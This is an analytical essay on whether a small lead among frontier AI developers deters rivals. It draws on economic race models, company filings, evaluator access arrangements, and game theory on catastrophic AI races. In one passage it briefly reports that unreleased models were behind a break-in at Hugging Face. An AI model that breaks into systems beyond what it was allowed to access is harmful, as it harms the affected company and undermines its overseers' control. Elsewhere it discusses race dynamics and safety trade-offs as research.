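Meta is the clearest case of a firm that fell far behind and kept competing. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a more capable version. By then Meta had also added Muse Ember, which scored 36 and cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. A firm that sells to customers might gain from offering a weaker model at a low price, which would gain it nothing in a race for a single prize.

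Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have stayed in the race too. The strongest of these models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on another of Artificial Analysis's indexes. Open-weight models also limit how far behind anyone can fall, because a newcomer can download one and build on it, whereas the follower in a patent race has to do all the research itself.

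Some firms did leave. Adept, an American start-up, said in June 2024 that continuing its original plan would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its models. Several of its founders joined Amazon. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, largely stopped building its own large models the same year. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training them had become too expensive even for a very well-funded start-up.

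Neither firm gave a rival's slight lead as its reason. Both faced costs they could not easily pay, which had grown partly because better-funded firms kept spending more. Their situation resembles that of a firm facing a large lead, which deters rivals in most of the models, including those where a small lead does not. The record of exits is still incomplete, because a firm that looked at the leaders in 2023 and decided not to start would have had nothing to announce.

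### Can the leader pay for its threat?

In Osborne's model of a race with a debt limit, the leader must be able to pay for a sprint even if it never expects to need one.

Anthropic's filing suggests that sprinting is expensive for AI firms too. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A firm that plans years ahead can reserve computers at a lower price than one that needs them next month.

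The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The firms in Fudenberg and colleagues' models cannot commit in advance to staying in the race. A company that must pay for its computers whatever happens comes closer to such a commitment, because it saves little by quitting. But Anthropic could use those computers to serve customers instead of doing research, so the contracts do not commit it to staying in a race for a breakthrough. The contracts could also become a burden if its revenue stopped growing.

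In the models, the leader usually has at least as much money as the follower, but among AI developers a follower may be richer and may be able to sprint for longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together had computing power equal to fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta held much of the rest, and both can pay for research out of their advertising profits.

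A leader may also choose not to sprint. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic's best internal model had gained 4.5 points on its index between September and November. At that rate, six weeks of progress would be about 3.4 points, slightly more than the gap between the two firms' best public models. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than this, because reinforcement learning on existing models can continue. Still, a firm that thought a narrow lead would make its rivals quit would have a strong reason to protect that lead.

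An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company has also adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Anthropic says it has talked with OpenAI about the pace of development (财联社, *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*, 2026). Neither firm is acting as if it expects the other to drop out soon.

### What rivals cannot see

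Rivals can buy each other's released models and test them the same day, but the released models are not the best ones. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell.

Kaplan's post made it possible to estimate the information lag. Anthropic's internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The best Claude model on sale in early December scored 179.4. Until Kaplan published these figures on 4 December, rivals had seen no released Anthropic model as strong as the one the company had in September, so the lag was more than two months.

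In Fudenberg and colleagues' model with a lag, a follower keeps racing if the leader's head start is no longer than the lag. OpenAI's public models were about two months behind on Anthropic's measure, where GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored slightly lower than a Claude model released in September. This comparison is only a rough guide because the theory assumes a known finishing line and identical firms, but it suggests that a two-month lead would be too small to make OpenAI quit even if everything else in the theory held.

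Publishing the figures did not settle who was ahead. OpenAI also gave the loss of an unreleased model, which was lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different data, so their curves can't be compared. Anthropic also has no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Each firm now knows that the other has an unreleased model better than the other's public ones, but neither can tell whose is best.

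Rivals might try to work out a firm's position from the computing power it uses. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate what it takes to train Claude. He said Anthropic trained most of the models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and some with far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates around 10²⁶ for Claude Opus. That could still be right, because McCandlish was describing most models, not all of them, but outsiders can't check.

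Even Anthropic's own hints could mislead. Willison (2025) quotes a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, but that future models would be much bigger. A reader could easily have concluded that the models of 2026 would pass that mark, but most of those models did not.

Misjudging a rival's efficiency matters for preemption because efficiency counts as part of a lead in Harris and Vickers's race. A rival that overestimates how much computing Anthropic needs will therefore underestimate how well placed Anthropic is. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, but he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their figures. The labs keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

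### What may the evaluators publish?

Outside evaluators can now see some information that rivals cannot. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff. The company cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

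METR's study between August and October gives an idea of how much this leaves out. METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. It could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

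This is the trade-off in Gill's model, where disclosure may discourage a follower but may also help it catch up. Anthropic evidently worries more about helping a follower. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the study thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. A rival can still learn from METR's published conclusions that the leader is speeding up, but not how far along it is.

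OpenAI started with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz reaches the same judgement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of assessors.

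EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot, which may prevent Apollo from reaching a firm finding. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A competitor would learn little about OpenAI's progress from even a full report on those tests, because these assessments are designed to judge safety rather than to show whether one firm is behind another.

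### What gets out anyway

Outsiders learn some things about unreleased models from what the models do. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Such a proof is close to the kind of disclosure that Kocourek describes, because anyone qualified can check it and it doesn't reveal how the firm trained the model. Accidents can also reveal progress, as when unreleased models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

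Employees also carry knowledge between developers when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor. Researchers who move will remember which experiments failed, even if they take no documents. A follower that hires them can learn where the leader stands and also shorten its own distance to the finish by avoiding some of the leader's mistakes.

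A dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, shows how much a rumour about a rival's work might matter. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science reported both accounts that month.

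If Buckmaster is right, a competitor joined the race because it heard of a rival's progress, and the news helped it decide where to look, whereas OpenAI's account implies that two groups were working on the same problem and neither deterred the other. On both accounts, the group that was apparently first to work on the method had to share the prize. It still gained something, since Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof in November that needed no outside force. Thompson and Kuhn found a similar pattern in patent races, where the winner takes more than its rivals but not everything.

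The speed of research may matter more than what firms know about each other's progress. Harris and Vickers's result depends on research becoming much more expensive as a firm hurries. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about a hundred years of single-agent work. A firm that can divide a problem among thousands of agents may be able to close a gap of months before its rival notices, in which case a small lead would not protect the rival. Training a new model is harder to divide this way, so this applies more to the discoveries firms make with models than to the models themselves.

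Firms could also become harder to observe. Mills reports a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing their strongest models and keep them for internal use. If they did, rivals would lose their most regular source of news about each other, and the information lag would grow.

The table sets each condition against the main evidence, with separate verdicts for the two contests.

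| Condition | Main evidence | Competition for customers | Race for a decisive breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known finishing line | Firms abandon benchmarks once scores approach the ceiling; OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster in 2026 | Fails | Fails, since nobody knows the distance |
| One winner | Several firms sell competing models at once; AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Fails | Possible, if the leader can keep its tools to itself |
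| No room for two | Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter and a loss in the next | Doubtful | Unknown, since nobody can value the prize |
| No leapfrogging | OpenAI led on Anthropic's index in 2025, and Anthropic narrowly in November 2026 | Fails | Probably fails while new methods keep appearing |
| Leader able to finance its threat | Anthropic has huge commitments and costly short-term contracts; Google and Meta have other income | Doubtful | Doubtful |
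| Progress that rivals can see | Rivals can test released models, but Anthropic's internal models were more than two months ahead | Partly holds | Fails for the models that matter most |

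## Would seeing rivals more clearly slow a dangerous AI race?

ε-preemption offers an argument for openness: a follower that could see it was beaten would quit, and the leader could then slow down. The argument would matter most where the research itself might cause a disaster, as many people fear of advanced AI. But a firm can learn two different things about a rival, how far it has got and whether it has stopped, and the two can have opposite effects.

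At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how far two such firms would go without an agreement.

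### How far two firms go when they see everything

In their model, both firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from what it has built. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster may occur and end both firms' profits permanently. The disaster's hazard rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it drops to zero once both have stopped.

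The race has no finish line, and because the firms move at the same speed, neither can fall behind without stopping. A firm only has to learn whether its rival has stopped.

Continuing raises all of a firm's future profits at some rate, but risks losing all of them at the hazard rate. The firm should stop when the hazard rate exceeds the growth rate of profits, but that growth rate depends on where its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use two reference points. The floor is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never leaves the starting point. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it always assumed its rival would advance no further. Such a firm is too optimistic, because it expects each step to put it ahead of a rival that is in fact keeping up.

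In one of their examples, the firms compete for market share. A firm with *x* years of development behind it, facing a rival with *y*, earns profits proportional to e^(0.3*x*) × e^*x*/(e^*x* + e^*y*), and the hazard rate after *t* years is 0.2e^(0.4*t*). If the firms are level and the rival stands still, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. The hazard rate reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years, which is the ceiling. A monopolist already has most of the market and gains less from further progress, so the floor comes earlier, at about 1.9 years. The chance of a disaster along the way is about 44 per cent if development ends at the floor and 78 per cent if it ends at the ceiling.

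Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, development always ends somewhere between these two points. The proof works backwards from the ceiling. If only one firm is still developing at the ceiling, its rival's progress is frozen, so the optimistic calculation is correct and the firm stops. It would also stop if its rival had quit earlier, because the model assumes that progress raises a firm's profits by a smaller percentage when its rival is further back.

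Suppose both firms reach the ceiling. If A stops, B sees that it is the only firm still developing and stops too, which ends the danger for both. If A carries on, the best it can hope for is that B stays where it is, and even that is worth less to A than stopping, so A stops. The reasoning that made the leader's threat credible in Osborne's race also makes it credible here that a firm will stop once its rival has.

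The floor holds because the last firm still developing has a rival at or beyond the starting point, so it gains at least as much from progress as a monopolist would. The two firms also would not stop together before the floor, since each would do better by continuing alone if the other stopped.

Perfect observation therefore prevents an endless race, but it doesn't make development safe. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for contests like the one above, both firms reach the ceiling. If a small lead had made one of them quit at the start, as in ε-preemption, the other would have stopped at the floor, and the chance of a disaster would have been 44 per cent instead of 78 per cent.

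### Each firm would rather stop second

Stopping is less attractive if the rival finds out late, because the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues until the news arrives. In the 1983 model with an information lag, the delay instead let a follower close a gap unseen. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the delay is random, with an average length of 1/*ω*. When the news arrives, a firm learns that its rival has stopped but not when, and a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing.

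Their simplest example shows how long a delay the firms can tolerate. Profits are e^(*αx* − *βy*), the hazard rate is a constant *λ*, and the firms discount the future at a rate *r*. With *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25, *λ* = 1 and *r* = 0.1 a year, a disaster would strike within a year on average if development continued. The hazard rate exceeds *α* from the start, so with immediate news both firms would stop at once. (These values break one condition in the paper, that *r* should exceed *α* − *β*, but the payoffs remain finite because the risk of disaster also reduces the value of the future.)

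For each unit of current profit, a firm can expect:

- 1/*r* = 10 if both firms stop now;
- 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) = 1.18 if both race forever;
- 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) = 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does;
- 0.74 + 9.26*ω*/(*ω* + 1.35) if it stops first and its rival follows on hearing the news.

Stopping first is better than racing forever if *ω* is above *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*), which is 1/15. The firms can therefore tolerate an average delay of up to 15 years, even though they expect a disaster within one. With a 15-year delay, the news has a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster, but a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the delay is any longer, the race can go on forever, because neither firm gains by stopping while the other continues. The limit is shorter for a less dangerous technology, and would fall to 7 years if *λ* were 0.6.

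With faster news, each firm is willing to stop but would rather its rival stopped first. If the news takes a month on average, stopping first is worth 9.06. If its rival stops first, a firm that carries on until it hears the news can expect 9.60. The result is a short war of attrition, because a month in which both firms carry on lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.60, more than the 0.54 gained by outlasting the rival.

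Fudenberg and Koh prove that if news arrives fast enough, the firms overshoot the ceiling on average by at most a multiple of the expected delay. In the example, their formula limits the expected overshoot to about 15 days if the news takes a day, and to about five months if it takes a week. The formula gives no limit if the average delay is longer than about 20 days, but both firms still eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example as long as the average delay is less than 15 years.

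### What if the rival might never stop?

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if it learned it was alone. A firm may instead fear that its rival will never stop, perhaps because the rival doesn't believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and any other rival "rational", and measure trust by the odds *ℓ* that the rival is rational.

Two rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on a date that each expects the other to choose, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow. In either case, a firm that stops beside a crazy rival gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 it would have had from racing, a loss of 0.44. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the firm gains if its rival is rational:

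- Stopping together is stable if *ℓ* × (10 − *V*_wait) is at least 0.44. Here *V*_wait is the value of carrying on until news arrives that the rival has stopped, or (*r* + *ω*)/(*r*(*ω* + *r* + *λ* − *α*)).
- Stopping first is worthwhile if *ℓ* × (*V*_first − 1.18) is at least 0.44, where *V*_first is the value of stopping first when the rival is sure to follow.

These two conditions divide levels of trust into three ranges. When trust is low, neither condition holds, and every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping together is stable but stopping first isn't worthwhile, so rational firms may either stop immediately or never stop. When trust is high, stopping first is worthwhile, and two rational firms can't both be certain to race forever.

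Faster news raises the payoff from stopping first (*V*_first), but it also raises the payoff from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped (*V*_wait). The table gives the payoffs when each firm thinks the other has about a one-in-twelve chance of being rational (*ℓ* = 0.09). The second and third columns assume that a rational rival stops now, and the fourth assumes that it stops only when it hears the news.

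| Average delay | Stop now, as a rational rival does | Wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a three-year delay, a firm does best to stop now if it expects a rational rival to do the same, and to race if it expects the rival to race on. With a one-year delay, waiting for proof is better than stopping now, so firms would not keep to an agreed stopping date. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so neither firm stops. With a three-month delay, stopping first is better than racing, and an endless race by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. At this level of trust, early stopping is no longer possible once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years. It becomes possible again below about seven months, when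 one firm stops first and the other follows.

Even then, the firms may not stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of *ℓ*′/*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the odds each firm gives that the other is rational and *ℓ*′ is the lowest odds at which stopping first is worthwhile. With a three-month delay in news and a one-in-twelve chance that the rival is rational, that limit is 56 per cent, and instant news would lower it only to 30 per cent. If each firm thought the other had an even chance of being rational, the limit would be under half a per cent even with the three-month delay. In this example, a firm would gain more from being thought rational than from being watched more closely.

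These firms need very little trust to stop because racing is so dangerous in this example. Firms that disagreed about the danger, or thought it small, would need much more.

### When knowing who is ahead makes firms less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which teams can choose how carefully to develop it, unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

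Suppose that every team knows every capability and that the best team leads the next by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its safety to *s* − *Δ*. Its expected payoff would then be *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The follower has no reason to challenge if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 produces a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 produces none.

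A small visible lead is therefore the most dangerous kind in this model, whereas in a deterministic race it ends the contest. The results differ because these teams choose only once, so the leader can't wait to see whether its rival challenges it. It has to sacrifice safety in advance, like the monopolist in the single round of bidding.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster with two teams:

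| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In the first row, it is more dangerous for teams to know their rivals' capabilities than to know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low, but it then wins only if its rival's capability is also low. When both capabilities are public, the teams take large risks whenever they are close, even if both are very capable. In the second row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

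In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). A country whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. They find that when capabilities are made public, some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety to win. For one set of values, the second effect outweighs the first only when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95 per cent. When luck matters more, a close rival gains less from cutting safety, so public information is safer than private.

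ε-preemption requires a race in which small leads are decisive, and those are the races in which Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness does harm. Evidence that AI developers overtake one another would, on this account, be a point in favour of letting them see each other's capabilities. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, and it could rise as a decisive breakthrough came closer.

One historical case that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss is the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force also believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles faster instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had proved its claims.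 That is doubtful, because the Americans already believed they were behind when they sped up, and a country that fears for its survival may not be able to quit.

Other causes of danger have little to do with what rivals can see. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. Dividing the same resources among more firms also shifts spending towards speed. Better information can give firms a selfish reason to slow down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may delay releasing its AI to learn from its rivals' experiments, although the advantage of moving first can also make firms release too early.

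### Seeing progress and seeing a stop

A firm that learns how much progress its rival has made can judge whether more effort could change who wins. This makes firms less reckless when they are far apart, but can make them more reckless when they are close. If a firm learns that its rival has stopped, it knows it can now end the danger by stopping too. This can lead firms to stop even when they are level, unless each waits for the other to stop first because it expects to find out when that happens.

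The distinction is clearest if a stop is final. Fudenberg and Koh assume it is, arguing that rebuilding teams and equipment would be too costly for a firm. A delay like the six weeks Anthropic announced in November 2026 is not a stop in this sense. If a firm can restart at any time, its rival has to keep checking that it hasn't, and the obvious way is to watch the firm's progress.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follow-up by the same two economists, firms can restart, and seeing a rival's progress early helps them cooperate. Each firm keeps to the pace of safety research as long as its rival appears to have done so, and races forever if it finds that the rival has not. The longer it takes firms to see each other's progress, the more a firm gains by cheating.

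Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20 per cent and lowers its rival's at 10 per cent, that firms discount the future at 15 per cent a year, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard rate is constant whenever released technology is ahead of safety. The equations then give three cases:

- If the hazard rate is below 5 per cent a year, the firms can't sustain restraint, however quickly they see each other's progress.
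- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they can sustain it if the lag is short enough. The longest tolerable lag is about one year at 5.5 per cent, two years at 6 per cent and eight years at 8 per cent.
- At 10 per cent or more, they can sustain it with any lag.

Racing remains an equilibrium in all three cases, so a short lag makes restraint possible without bringing it about.

A firm can also open up by publishing its findings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would choose the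 slower pace without being told to, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. Gan notes that real publication is late and incomplete. The effect depends on rivals being able to use the findings, so publishing test scores alone would not produce it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that verification slows a race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. A possible reason, based on Armstrong's model, is that two developers have the most to gain from cutting corners when they learn they are almost level just before a decisive breakthrough.

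An inspector could avoid some of this danger by reporting less. In the equilibrium that sustains restraint, a firm needs to know only whether its rival has kept to the agreed pace. Embedded evaluators could report this as a yes or no, without publishing the scores that show who is ahead. They would have to be very reliable, because in that equilibrium a single false alarm would start a permanent race.
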